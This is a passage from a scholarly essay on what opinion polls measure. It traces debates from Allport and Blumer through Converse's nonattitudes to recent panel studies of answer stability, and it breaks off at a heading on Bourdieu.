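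The Digest's poll had been a mixture of a petition and a sample survey. Anyone who received a card could answer, but answering took a little effort, and people angry with the president were more likely to make it. The result was in effect a huge petition that readers mistook for a sample. It failed as a forecast, but it did show that a great many Americans disliked the New Deal enough to send back a card.

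Polls also gave governments a new way to influence the opinions they measured. According to Igo, Roosevelt used them less to learn what the public wanted than to win support for decisions he had already made. His private pollsters, Hadley Cantril and Gerard Lambert, advised him on how to "correct" the attitudes they reported.

### Allport's individuals

Floyd Allport's 1937 essay gave this new kind of research a theory, although he wasn't simply defending the pollsters. He argued that public opinion did not exist apart from individuals. People who said that the public had changed its mind about slavery between 1830 and 1930 were, he thought, imagining a single being that lived through the whole century. A scientist could find only one set of individuals who largely agreed in 1830 and a different set who largely agreed in 1930.

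Allport thought that many people who rejected the idea of a group mind still talked as if they believed in one. His example was "the country voted dry", a phrase about the prohibition of alcohol that leaves out the minority who voted against it. He also attacked what he called the journalistic fallacy, the belief that whatever newspapers or speakers present as public opinion is widely held. Magazines would collect editorials from different regions and offer them as the nation's view without evidence of what their readers thought.

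On this theory, counting individuals is the right way to study opinion, and a result such as "60% of adults favour the tax" describes all there is to find about who favours it. But the theory also implies that pollsters presented their results wrongly, because "America Speaks" and "What America Thinks" contain the same fallacy as "the country voted dry".

Allport defined public opinion as a situation in which many individuals favour or oppose some definite proposal of widespread importance "in such a proportion of number, intensity, and constancy" that they are likely to affect what happens. An ordinary poll measures only the number. Measuring intensity requires further questions, and measuring constancy requires asking the same people again. The American majority for birth control, which had failed to move legislatures, was large enough to meet Allport's definition but probably not intense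 enough. By this standard, many poll results are not public opinion, even if every respondent answered sincerely.

In a footnote he conceded that it might become valid to treat public opinion as an entity if researchers learned to measure such an alignment of people as a force in society. He still preferred to study individuals, because he thought their attitudes were more dependable than the shifting patterns those attitudes formed together. Converse's repeated interviews later tested this factual assumption.

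By 1940 Allport was more critical of actual polls. In *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion*, he welcomed accurate polling as a cure for pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what most others think. They tend to assume that others share their views, and propagandists can easily persuade them that a position has majority support. But he objected to questions that let people only approve or disapprove of one plan, when they might have preferred another between two extremes. He also wanted pollsters to ask respondents what they would do.

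His most original complaint was that polls asked people about the nation instead of about themselves. In a preliminary count of 198 questions from Gallup's polls between 1937 and 1940, questions about the nation outnumbered personal ones by three to one. His example of a national question was "should the United States increase the size of its army?" Like Lippmann, he doubted that ordinary people could judge such a policy. But they did know how they were faring, what they wanted for themselves and what they would give up to get it.

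Questions that ask people only what they want for themselves would be easier to answer and might well produce more reliable data. But they would miss the views they hold as citizens, which are a large part of what people mean by public opinion. For example, a childless taxpayer can want better schools, and someone too old to fight can oppose a war.

### The failure of 1948

In 1948 all the major pollsters forecast that Thomas Dewey would defeat President Harry Truman, but Truman won. The pollsters had partly misjudged who would vote. Roper admitted that his usual allowance for working-class turnout had proved wrong. Black Americans also voted in larger numbers than usual, partly because of Truman's support for civil rights. Gallup was surprised by how many women with low incomes and little schooling had voted, and suggested that unions, churches and party machines had pressured them.

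Pollsters had won clients through their election forecasts, and they began to lose clients after their errors in 1948. Walt Disney's company was among those that cancelled contracts with Gallup. Eight days after the vote, the Social Science Research Council, an American body that supports research, appointed a committee of inquiry because it feared that a long controversy would discredit attitude research in general. The committee identified eight steps in forecasting where error could enter, and saw no reason to think that errors as large as those of 1948 were unlikely to recur.

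The main remedy was to limit interviewers' choice of whom to question. In 1949 pollsters began experimenting with probability sampling, in which chance selects the respondents. Under quotas, an interviewer who needed a poor man over fifty could pick the most approachable one she saw. Now she had to find the person at a particular address, and she couldn't make that person open the door. One of Roper's interviewers in New York, Elizabeth Wagner, reported that doormen threw her out of expensive buildings, while in Harlem she found no lists of tenants and no individual doorbells to count.

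The *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research* (1949) record the profession's first full meeting after the 1948 election. The association's president, Elmo Wilson, said that opinion research had suffered "a set-back, but by no means an eclipse". He wanted the profession to set and enforce its own standards, and asked members to consider a review board to do this.

The failure did little harm to the belief that polls, when done properly, measure public opinion. Critics had judged the pollsters by comparing their forecast with the vote count, so the obvious lesson was to improve sampling and turnout predictions. Blaming turnout even protected the issue polls to some extent, since a pollster can be right about what people prefer and wrong about which of them will vote. No issue poll had publicly failed, because there was never an official count to contradict one. Yet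 the mistaken ideas about workers, Black Americans and women that spoiled the forecast had also shaped the samples behind years of reports on American public opinion.

Stuart Rice, who spoke at the same meeting, came closer to questioning the equation. He wondered whether pollsters had rushed to put statistical methods to practical use before anyone understood the basic nature of opinion. He said that the categories "for" and "against" conceal endless differences between the people in them, and that outside elections a simple majority may not mean very much. He asked whether a poll about Cadillacs should give extra weight to people on Park Avenue, who could afford one, and whether a poll about tractors should give them less than full weight. Wilson had put three proposals to the members that evening, for the review board, a committee on technical development and local branches, but none of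 them dealt with what a poll measures.

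## Blumer's 1947 case against sampling individuals

In December 1947, Herbert Blumer read a paper to the American Sociological Society in New York asking whether polls dealt with public opinion at all. Pollsters still had a good record of forecasts at the time, ten months before the 1948 election. The *American Sociological Review* printed the paper with replies the next year. Blumer thought that pollsters could measure individuals' opinions perfectly and still miss public opinion, because public opinion forms among organised groups that differ in power.

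Blumer called it a "dubious assumption" that people gave interviewers valid answers, but he accepted it for the sake of argument and asked what a poll would be worth if it were true. His objection would therefore stand even with better questions and franker respondents.

### What pollsters had failed to define

Blumer first argued that anyone who studies a class of things scientifically needs some way of telling what belongs to the class. He found no such criterion in the pollsters' work. He also found no studies that tested a general proposition about public opinion, and hardly any generalisations despite all the polls on record. He admitted that researchers sometimes reach a definition only late in their work, but he thought pollsters were too attached to their technique to look for one or to ask whether the technique suited its subject.

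Blumer thought that a pollster who replied that public opinion is whatever public opinion polls poll gave up the right to present the results as findings about public opinion in the ordinary sense. A minister who reads that public opinion opposes a tax may infer that she will have trouble passing it, but that definition gives her no reason to think so.

Blumer's charge that pollsters had no concept of public opinion was too sweeping. Allport had published a definition ten years earlier, and in 1940 he compared polls with his own description of public opinion. Pollsters were discussing the subject too. The contents list of the National Opinion Research Center's *Second International Conference* (1948) includes a September 1947 session entitled "What is the Effective Public Opinion Universe?" Theodore Newcomb, a social psychologist who replied to Blumer in print, argued that pollsters did have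 a concept of public opinion. According to Arnold, he thought it was more empirical than its rivals and closer to the reality of the population. This answers the charge, but Blumer also argued that the concept pollsters used was wrong.

### From groups to decisions

Blumer presented his account as a series of commonplaces that he said he almost blushed to mention. Much of collective life consists of the actions of groups such as corporations, trade associations, unions and farmers' organisations. These groups differ in power and prestige, and each has leaders who decide its policy and speak for it. When a group wants something, it usually needs a decision from someone else, such as a congressman or an administrator, so it puts pressure on that person. The official then has to weigh the demands she receives.

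Public opinion forms largely as such groups take positions and clash. Blumer noted that a group's position need not be what its members think. Many may support it without understanding it, some may not care, and others may disagree but not rebel against the leaders who speak for them. In this respect his groups resemble Gilbert's committees, which can believe something individual members doubt. But Blumer didn't require a joint commitment, only that leaders spoke on the group's behalf and that other people responded to what they said as the group's view.

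The groups and some influential individuals then press their views on officials through letters, telegrams, petitions, lobbies and personal meetings. For Blumer, public opinion "in any realistic sense", which he also called effective public opinion, is the pattern of views that reaches the people who have to act on it. Officials consider a view only as far as they think it counts, which depends mostly on who backs it and what those people might do. Blumer admitted that nobody knew much about how officials make this judgement.

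Public opinion in this sense is a set of views, usually opposed to one another, some of which belong to groups, rather than an attitude that the whole country holds. A union may have a collective attitude towards a strike law and an employers' association the opposite one, while the nation has none. So Blumer's account gives no more support than Allport's to a headline about what America thinks.

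A pollster who draws individuals at random and counts them equally learns nothing about this structure. Blumer complained that she can't tell an archbishop from a travelling labourer. She doesn't know whether a respondent has followers, belongs to a group that is active on the issue, or will forget the subject within a week. The usual questions about age, sex, income and education don't help much, because two fifty-year-old farmers may have the same income and schooling even though one runs the state farmers' union and the other never leaves his farm.

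### The same poll on a farm subsidy

Imagine a congressional committee is deciding whether to keep a subsidy for wheat farmers. The chair's district has 500,000 adults. A poll of 1,000 of them finds 60% against the subsidy and 40% in favour.

If the minority is organised, 6,000 of the subsidy's supporters might belong to a farmers' union. Its officers visit the chair with a banker and a grain merchant, 4,000 members write to her, and she knows the union will campaign against her if she votes against the subsidy. The opponents mildly dislike paying for it, and fifty of them write. Effective opinion therefore strongly favours keeping the subsidy.

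If there were no union but everyone held the same views, the poll result would still be 60 to 40, but nobody would call meetings or tell farmers when the committee will vote. The chair would still receive more letters for the subsidy than against it, 200 to 50, but no delegation would come, and she could end the subsidy at little risk.

A pollster could detect some of the difference by asking people how strongly they feel, whether they belong to an organisation and whether they have written to the chair. But the union's members are only 1.2% of adults, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about twelve of them and probably none of its officers. Splichal reports that the political scientist V. O. Key considered the scarcity of influential people in samples the most important gap in what surveys revealed about public opinion. Key also warned that a dissenting 10% might include determined opponents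 who control crucial points in the machinery of government.

Researchers can draw a separate sample of such people, or study the groups directly. Philip Meyer (1990), who wanted reporters to use social science methods, thought they did their best work when they sorted out conflicts between interest groups, measured each group's support and estimated its likely effect. He complained that journalists too often treated polls as referendums because the idea is easy to understand.

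In 2013, American pollsters found 90% support for universal background checks on gun buyers, but the Senate blocked the legislation. The sociologist Herbert Gans (2013) observed that the news media had presented answers to pollsters' questions as the expression of public opinion. As with the farm subsidy, a large majority in a poll didn't prevail. The case is weaker evidence that organised gun owners outweighed everyone else, since 54 of the 100 senators supported the checks in the key vote and the measure failed because Senate procedure required 60.

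### Votes, toothpaste and referendums

Polling's success in elections doesn't show that sampling works for decisions on which people have unequal influence. Blumer attributed that success to the equal weight of ballots, and thought sampling worked in consumer research for a similar reason, since people buy their toothpaste separately. A pollster might use the poll on the wheat subsidy to accurately forecast a referendum on it and still be wrong about what the committee will do.

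Gerhart Wiebe (1957) made a similar admission from inside the profession. He wrote that there were countless cases in which polls showed public support for something and the decision went against it, or the reverse. On issues not settled by a vote, he wrote, pollsters had no hypotheses about how opinion affected the outcome, and became providers of "incidental information". He thought the difficulty arose where opinion took effect in a form that was not "fungible". Ballots are interchangeable and can be added up, but there is no obvious way to add a delegation of bankers to 4,000 letters.

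Gallup claimed that a poll works as a referendum. Blumer replied that this was a proposal about what public opinion ought to be. Wanting the government to give every citizen's view equal weight doesn't make a poll an accurate description of a society where some views carry more weight than others.

He also doubted the proposal, because a referendum of the whole population would include a great many people who were indifferent to the issue. He would rather improve public opinion by arousing and organising the people who recognised that they had an interest in the issue. In a footnote he allowed that such a referendum could at best serve as a "corrective supplement".

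The footnote is a large concession, because officials need some way to check what groups claim. In *Rethinking the Role of Public Opinion Polls in American Democracy*, Toff quotes Key's 1942 remark that polls could help deflate "the extreme claims of pressure groups". Such a check matters even on Blumer's theory, because the number of people who agree with a group is part of its backing, and its leaders have good reason to exaggerate that number.

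### Influence and opinion

When the farmers lose their union, public opinion in Blumer's sense changes a great deal, even though nobody changes their mind about the subsidy. One objection is that he described influence and called it opinion. He could exclude some kinds of influence, such as bribes, because he counted only views that people press on officials. But a grain merchant who says he favours the subsidy and will pay for an opponent's campaign if the chair votes against it is expressing a view with a great deal of backing. On Blumer's account, he alone might make up a large part of public opinion in the district.

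Another problem is that Blumer's definition of public opinion excludes the views of people such as Allport's silent Germans and Italians, because those views never reached anyone who would act on them. Under this definition, nobody could accuse a government of defying public opinion by silencing such people, though people ordinarily do say this of such a government. Blumer wrote that an opinion which never reached decision-makers would be "impotent and meaningless as far as affecting the action" of society. This is true, but most people can still hold an opinion that has no effect.

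In Blumer's favour, people also speak of public opinion as a force, as when they say that a minister bowed to it or that it brought down a government. Scattered preferences can't do this until somebody organises them or gives people a chance to vote. Allport, too, had reserved the term for opinion that was likely to affect events. So Blumer was right that a percentage is poor evidence of political force, but his argument doesn't show that "public opinion" can only mean such a force. Pierre Bourdieu later made a related distinction more clearly by using a separate term, "mobilised opinion", for the opinion that organised groups press for.

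### Tracing opinion backwards

Blumer had asked several sampling experts how to sample a structure whose parts influence one another. All but one looked at him as if the question were idiotic. His hunch was that researchers should start with the people who have to act and trace back the channels through which views reach them.

In the wheat district, a researcher would begin with the chair's letters. She might notice that 3,000 of them use the same wording and trace them to the union's office. There she could learn which branches had asked for a campaign, then look into the meetings where farmers first complained about prices. At each stage she would record who took up the complaint and what support it gained. Blumer thought such work might eventually produce a model of how opinion develops, and that the model might lead to a realistic way of sampling opinion, but he wasn't sure that anyone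 could build such a model.

Unlike the poll, this method could show whether 4,000 letters came from 4,000 worried farmers or from the efforts of one energetic official. But because it starts with views that reached decision-makers, it misses people who never made themselves heard, whom a random sample would include.

Later research gives some support to Blumer's account of how officials judge opinion. Toff cites the political scientist Susan Herbst, who found that state government officials tended to discount polls and pay more attention to media reports and the demands of interest groups. He also cites Martin Gilens's finding that politicians defer much more to the most affluent Americans than to the middle class and the poor.

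### Officials who read polls

Forty years after Blumer's talk, Converse (1987) argued in *Changing Conceptions of Public Opinion in the Political Process* that poll results met Blumer's own criterion for public opinion. By that criterion, public opinion consists of the views that reach those who must act and that they take into account, and officials now paid close attention to polls.

There is good evidence that officials take notice of polls. Sudman (1982) shows with historical examples that presidents since Franklin Roosevelt have used polls to win elections and to help form policy. In *Rethinking Public Opinion*, Fitzgerald (2008) observes that officials commonly discuss changes in the national mood in the language of polling reports. Polls can also carry more weight than the groups that Blumer thought officials listened to. In an extract from his 1986 book, translated as *Les sondages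 et la transformation de l'opinion publique* (2001), Benjamin Ginsberg argues that when a poll conflicts with another account of public opinion, people almost always presume that the poll is right. If a poll contradicts a union leader, for example, they suspect him of misrepresenting his members.

The committee chair can use a 60/40 result to tell the farmers that most of her constituents disagree with them. Ginsberg says that legislators often use local polls this way against activists and pressure groups. His best-known example is the "silent majority" that President Richard Nixon claimed to govern for. Nixon's spokesmen cited polls to argue that demonstrators didn't represent most Americans. Ginsberg concedes that this was probably true, but he says that many of the silent Americans were silent because they had no firm opinion on the issues, and that the administration was using polls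 against the people who had one.

Converse's reply meets Blumer's criterion, but it shows only that officials now take poll results into account, among other things. An editorial meets the same criterion if an official reads it and thinks it matters, and nobody would say that it therefore measures public opinion. Polls also influence officials partly because officials already believe that polls measure public opinion. If officials stopped believing this, polls might no longer meet Blumer's criterion, even though they would count individual answers as accurately as before.

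### What politicians think their constituents want

If polls had given politicians a clear picture of their constituents, politicians should be able to say roughly how many constituents support a policy. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) tested this in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*. In 2012 and 2014 they surveyed 3,765 American state-level legislative politicians, on nine issues in all. They asked what percentage of people in the politician's district would agree with a statement, and compared the guesses with estimates from large surveys of the public. Few respondents in such surveys live in any one district, so they used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each one. The model estimates how people of different ages, races, levels of education and so on answer in each area, then weights these estimates by how many people of each kind live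 in the district.

Politicians of both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans did so more. In an earlier paper on the 2012 survey, *What Politicians Believe About Their Constituents* (2013), Broockman and Skovron reported that conservative politicians overestimated it by more than 20 percentage points on average, and liberal politicians by several points. A politician who made a 20-point error would mistake a majority for a minority in a district where 55% supported a liberal policy, putting support at 35%.

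The likely explanation fits Blumer's account. Broockman and Skovron found that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact legislators, above all Republican ones, so politicians may have assumed that the people they heard from were typical. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found a similar pattern among senior congressional staff. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information had a more distorted idea of constituents' opinions. Staff also tended to assume that constituents shared their own views.

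Politicians outside the United States make this error too. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland for *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative than They Really Are?*, and most overestimated how conservative the public was. Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate Politicians*, found that representatives in the same four countries were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public preferences. The representatives even misjudged the preferences of their own party's voters.

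The researchers can call these politicians wrong only by treating a constituency's opinion as the share of its people who would give a certain answer, with every person counting equally, and by assuming that the surveys and the statistical model estimate that share well. They asked the politicians for a percentage of the people in the district, so a follower of Blumer can't defend the guesses by saying that the politicians correctly perceived which side was pressing harder. The politicians seem to have mistaken the people who contacted them for the people they represented. Blumer's theory helps to explain this mistake, but researchers can detect it only by counting individuals.

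### Adorno on candidates and brands

The German philosopher and sociologist Theodor Adorno shared Blumer's suspicion of counting separate individuals but was more interested in where their opinions came from. In *Opinion Research and Publicness* (1964), he traced polling partly to market research. He noted that preferences for candidates differed much less from preferences for brands than one would expect if voters were independent and mature citizens. He thought that newspapers and other media shaped what people believed while claiming to express it. In his view, a researcher who treated the resulting answers as the foundation of social reality mistook an effect of social conditions for a cause.

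Adorno nevertheless saw a use for polls that Blumer had not discussed. By asking people what they thought and studying the information they had received, researchers could find out how far the media spoke for them and how far their opinions were their own. He thought such research could become social criticism, even if the researchers did not intend it. It requires treating individual answers as evidence, but also asking how each respondent came to hold the opinion, as Blumer had wanted to do for the views that reached officials.

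## Converse's panel of 1956–1960 and answers given without attitudes

Blumer accepted, for the sake of argument, that people give interviewers valid answers. Allport went further and thought individuals' attitudes were more dependable than the patterns they formed together. Philip Converse could test both assumptions, because the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and asked them the same policy questions each time. This kind of study, called a panel, shows whether a person who said yes two years earlier still says yes, which separate polls of different people can't.

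Converse reported in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that, on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side when asked again two years later. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. Yet the national totals hardly moved. In *Nonattitudes* (1981), a review of the dispute that followed, Smith points out that if all these changes of side had been real conversions, the converts in each direction would have had to be almost equal in number.

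People's answers were most stable on school desegregation and on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing. They were less stable on foreign aid, and least stable on whether the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". Converse thought answers were less stable on questions less related to jobs and familiar groups of people.

Party loyalty was far more stable than any of these opinions. Between 1956 and 1958, only about a fifth of people who stated their party loyalty both times moved between Democrat, Independent and Republican. Converse found this ironic, because in theory a party is a means to the policies its supporters want, so people should be more attached to the policies than to the party.

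Converse estimated that 18 in 20 congressmen would have kept their positions over two years. But he inferred this from their votes in Congress, since nobody had interviewed the same congressmen repeatedly.

### A stable group and a random group

The third interview was important because two interviews aren't enough to distinguish real change from random fluctuation (Zaller and Feldman 1992). If people had gradually been changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have predicted their 1960 answers better than their 1956 answers did, but Converse found that both predicted them equally well.

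Suppose a question has two equally popular answers, and 65% of people give the same answer two years later while 35% switch. The correlation between the two sets of answers, which would be 1 if nobody switched and 0 if everyone guessed, is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. If people's real opinions change at this rate in each two-year period, regardless of what people thought before that period, the correlation over four years should be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and only about 55% of people would be on the same side in 1960 as in 1956. In a panel like Converse's, however, the four-year correlation would still be about 0.3.

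Converse proposed that the population contained two kinds of people. Some had a fixed opinion and always gave it. The rest had none and chose at random each time. He called this the "black and white" model. If *s* is the share of people with fixed opinions, then all of them give the same answer twice, as do half of the others by luck:

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.65, so *s* = 0.30.

For 1,000 people, the model gives these numbers:

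| | Fixed opinion | Answering at random | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Same side in 1956 and 1958 | 300 | 350 | 650 |
| Same side all three times | 300 | 175 | 475 |

The length of time between interviews makes no difference in this model. People with fixed opinions give the same answer each time, and the rest answer at random, so their answers in 1960 are unrelated to those they gave in 1958 or 1956. Even among people who gave the same answer three times, more than a third were guessing, and their answers don't show which ones.

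Converse tested the model by dividing people according to their first two answers. Under the model, anyone who switched must have been guessing, so their 1958 and 1960 answers should be uncorrelated. Those who didn't switch include both guessers and people with real attitudes, so the correlation among them should be positive but well below 1. In the table it would be 300/650, or 0.46.

Converse first tested the model on the question about the roles of government and private business in power and housing. He expected this question to fit the model best because it was remote from most people's lives and little had happened to change the minds of those with firm views. The model predicted correlations of 0.00 for the switchers and 0.47 for the others. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49.

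The other questions fitted the model less well. Converse gave 0.07 and 0.35 as an example of the results. He thought it was still roughly right for these questions, but that a small "third force" of people had moved from one genuine opinion to another. Events such as the 1957 confrontation over school integration at Little Rock might well have changed some minds.

### Different publics for different issues

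Converse considered the many random answers nonattitudes. He didn't think the respondents were lying. Some answered because they wanted to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant, and might not think about the subject again until another interviewer called.

Of the about 1,100 people who gave all three interviews, some 500 said at least once that they didn't know or had no opinion on the power and housing question, and about 140 others said at least once that it depended. After Converse also excluded people whose answers were unstable, fewer than 20% of the electorate remained. He called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public".

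Converse estimated the size of eight issue publics, and none included a clear majority. A few people belonged to all eight and a few to none, and each of these groups was more than five times as large as chance would produce. But mostly, different issues interested different people. One man might have firm views on policies towards Black Americans and none on foreign aid, while his neighbour had firm views only on foreign aid.

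A controversy can dominate politics and still have a small public. When television broadcast the congressional hearings that ended the anti-communist campaign of the early 1950s, 30% of a national sample couldn't name a single senator or congressman investigating communism. Converse took this figure from Samuel Stouffer's contemporary research.

Converse's findings partly support Blumer, who had complained that polls counted people indifferent to an issue. Converse thought that only members of an issue public wrote to newspapers or changed their votes because of the issue. But his issue publics included people on opposite sides, and because he defined membership by stable answers, they could also include people who had never discussed the issue with anyone. An issue public therefore does not have a collective attitude, though it is a better place to look for opinion than the whole population.

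If Converse was right, many of the 60% who favour the drinks tax in a poll may be guessing. That would not settle whether their guesses cancel out in the total.

### Stable opinions with unreliable answers

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, analysed the same interviews and concluded that vague questions, rather than the people answering them, caused nearly all the inconsistency. In his model, everyone has a true position, but each answer also contains measurement error, which differs from one interview to the next. If the true positions don't change, the correlation between answers stays low however far apart the interviews are, as in Converse's panel.

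The two theories can produce identical results. Suppose that nobody guesses and everyone leans one way, with half the population on each side. Each person gives the answer they favour 77.4% of the time and the other answer 22.6% of the time. The chance that someone answers the same way twice is then

0.774² + 0.226² ≈ 0.65,

and the chance that they answer the same way three times is

0.774³ + 0.226³ ≈ 0.475.

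These are the totals in the table above, 650 and 475 people in 1,000, although here everyone has a real leaning. Converse's test again gives correlations of 0 and 0.46, so it still doesn't separate the theories. A fourth interview would begin to separate them. Converse's model predicts that about 388 people would stay on the same side all four times, compared with 361 if everyone has a real leaning. The real questions offered more than two answers and didn't divide people evenly, so Converse's test may have had more power than it has here, but a good fit was still weaker evidence for nonattitudes than it looked.

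Converse had considered a version of this objection in a note. He admitted that the people he called random might instead be perfectly torn between the two answers, but thought this absurd. He also said there was no need to assume that anyone favoured an answer with a probability of, say, 0.7 or 0.8. The assumption is indeed unnecessary, but the example shows that such people could have produced the same pattern.

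Achen's method can't rule out nonattitudes because it corrects the correlations for error on the assumption that everyone has a true position. A person who guesses therefore counts as having a position near the middle and a lot of error. Applying this kind of correction to the 1,000 people in the table would make their attitudes appear perfectly stable, even though 700 of them have none.

A better test is whether some people are much less consistent than others. Achen found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions. Converse had searched the interviews for people who raised an issue without prompting, and found that their answers on that issue were almost as stable as party loyalty. This is probably Converse's strongest evidence, because the questions were no clearer for these people, yet apparently could be reliable for them alone. It suggests that stable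 answers depend more on interest in the particular issue than on general ability to understand a survey.

John Pierce and Douglas Rose (1974) also defended the respondents. According to Smith, they held that attitudes were stable but that people's answers varied around them, partly because of temporary influences and partly because the questions were imprecise. They rejected the conclusion that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes on such issues. A real attitude could produce changing answers. For example, a voter who favours racially mixed schools but dislikes federal interference might agree that Washington should enforce integration one year and disagree the next.

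Smith replied that such influences undoubtedly exist, but he saw little reason to think they explained all the variation. He also criticised Converse for dividing people so sharply. Someone who understands a question and forms a view on the spot has more of an opinion than someone who doesn't know what the words mean, and less of one than a lifelong campaigner.

Smith's review includes evidence that doesn't depend on panels. When interviewers offer "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey of American adults, 4.7% said they didn't know where they stood on a liberal-conservative scale when interviewers didn't mention that option, and 22.4% said so when they did. In a Gallup poll from the same period, 96% of people had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but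 a quarter didn't know whether it was balanced and only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was.

Someone who doesn't know about the deficit may still have an attitude towards debt. The "don't know" experiments are stronger evidence that people answer without having attitudes, because similar people give an opinion or decline to, depending on whether the interviewer makes it easy to decline.

### What averaging can show

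In 2008 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued that researchers could remove much of the error by averaging a person's answers to many questions on the same broad subject, since one careless answer makes little difference to an average. They found that people's positions on such subjects were much more stable than their answers to single questions, and concluded that most people have stable opinions on broad policy subjects.

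The effect can be large. If the correlation between interviews is 0.3 for each question, and the questions all measure the same stable attitude with independent errors, then averaging *k* of them gives a correlation of

0.3*k* / (1 + 0.3(*k* − 1)).

With five questions this comes to 0.68, and with ten to 0.81.

But Converse's two groups can produce the same correlation. Suppose 300 people consistently take the liberal or the conservative side on all ten questions, and the other 700 guess every time. The guessers' answers mostly cancel out, so they end up near the middle of the scale, while the 300 stay at the ends. The correlation over time is again 0.81, although 70% of people have no attitude on any of the questions. This is an extreme case, since Converse found that issue publics only partly overlapped. Still, a stable average for the population doesn't show that most of its members have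 stable attitudes.

Averaging also assumes that the questions are all about the same thing. A woman may have a settled dislike of government spending, which ten questions would reveal, but no opinion about electric power. Even if her general outlook is real, it doesn't show someone reading a poll on the drinks tax whether her answer expresses an attitude towards the tax.

### Panels since 2006

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied the reasoning behind Converse's third interview to far more questions. In work included in Kiley's *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes* (2021), they examined 183 measures from the General Social Survey, which interviewed people three times at two-year intervals between 2006 and 2014. They tested whether people who changed an answer kept the new one or tended to return to an earlier position.

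One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or accidental, about 129 of those people should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is the evidence for lasting change.

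Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 measures, and on the rest they found it in at most 5% of people. They called this pattern "settled dispositions". The name can mislead, because someone who guesses every time will also show no lasting change. Kiley acknowledged this and tried to separate people who guess from people with settled dispositions in a second study of 544 questions from ten panels, including Converse's.

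That study sorted people into those who stayed on one side, those who switched sides once and stayed there, and those who vacillated, giving answers that varied at random. On gay marriage, he estimated that 51% held a stable opinion between 2006 and 2014, 44% vacillated and 5% made a lasting change. On most of the 544 questions, more people vacillated than held a stable opinion. Converse's panel had the highest average rate of vacillation, but it wasn't exceptional.

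Kiley's method can't show that all the vacillators lacked attitudes, since people with weak leanings would often end up in that group. On gay marriage, the vacillators moved around the answer scale about three times as much as the opinion holders, which Kiley took as evidence against a model in which everyone has similar errors. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because he had sorted people largely by whether they changed sides. The strength of their answers is more informative. On gay marriage, 73% of the opinion holders' answers were "strong" ones, compared with 25% of the vacillators' answers that took a side.

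He also found support for issue publics. Across 166 General Social Survey questions, people who gave stable answers to one question were only very slightly more likely to give stable answers to another, with an average correlation of 0.04. The stronger links were mostly between related subjects. This pattern is hard to explain if stability comes from being better at answering surveys. But the publics could be narrower than a researcher might expect. A stable view on abortion after rape or for a woman's health did not predict a stable view on abortion because of poverty.

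### The same question twice in one survey

Panels leave years between interviews, so people's circumstances and the meaning of a question can change. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, avoided this by repeating a question within a single survey. In most of their questions, people chose between two candidates or policies, each described by a list of features. After several similar choices, the first one appeared again. Such lists are hard to remember, and in earlier research using the same design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a question twice.

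In 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people gave a different answer when asked a second time. If everyone had guessed, the average would have been 50%. In a 1948 panel in Elmira, New York, where interviewers asked people about voting twice, a month apart, the figure was somewhere between 11% and 33%.

A switching rate of 23% fits a population in which 46% guess and 54% never change their answers. It also fits one in which everyone has a preference and expresses it about 87% of the time. Jenke and King favour an explanation closer to the second. They argue that human choice is partly random even when people know what they want, and that neither missing preferences nor bad questions are the main cause of switching. In four experiments, they compared older questions from a national election survey with improved versions. The improvements had no statistically significant effect on how often people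 switched.

They also argue that surveys could not have produced decades of systematic findings if people had no real preferences. This is less convincing, because a minority with firm views could produce those patterns while everyone else answered at random. They have more direct evidence that respondents switched answers almost as often when they had fixed knowledge of their own preferences. If people who know what they want also switch, switching alone doesn't show that someone has a nonattitude. Converse may therefore have counted some people with real opinions as guessers, though this doesn't show how many.

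Other explanations of changing answers are possible. Zaller and Feldman argue that people hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind.

### Whether values are steadier than policy opinions

The panels support the usual expectation that values outlast opinions on policy, but only for some subjects. Kiley compared questions on different topics while allowing for their format, since people are more consistent when they have fewer answers to choose from. Answers about religion and sex were slightly steadier than answers about politics, while answers about morality in general were less steady.

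People answered more consistently about particular moral rules, such as the one against extramarital sex, than about whether morality is a personal matter. Their answers about specific policies were also often steadier than their answers to broad questions about the role of government, although they were quite inconsistent about how much the government should spend on particular programmes. Party loyalty was again steadier than a person's position on a scale from liberal to conservative.

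Kiley suggests that people work from particular cases towards general principles and have trouble reconciling them. If so, many people may not hold the general values that surveys ask about. But Achen's argument about vague questions also applies. Someone asked whether morality is a personal matter might think of sexual behaviour one year and fraud the next, and give different answers without changing her values.

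A pollster who wants to know how much people value health could therefore ask about several specific choices, such as a drinks tax, a smoking ban and a longer wait for some other public service. The combined answers would probably be steadier than answers to the question "How important is health?" But people can support such measures for reasons other than health, so the pollster would also have to ask them why.

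## Bourdieu's study of French polls on education

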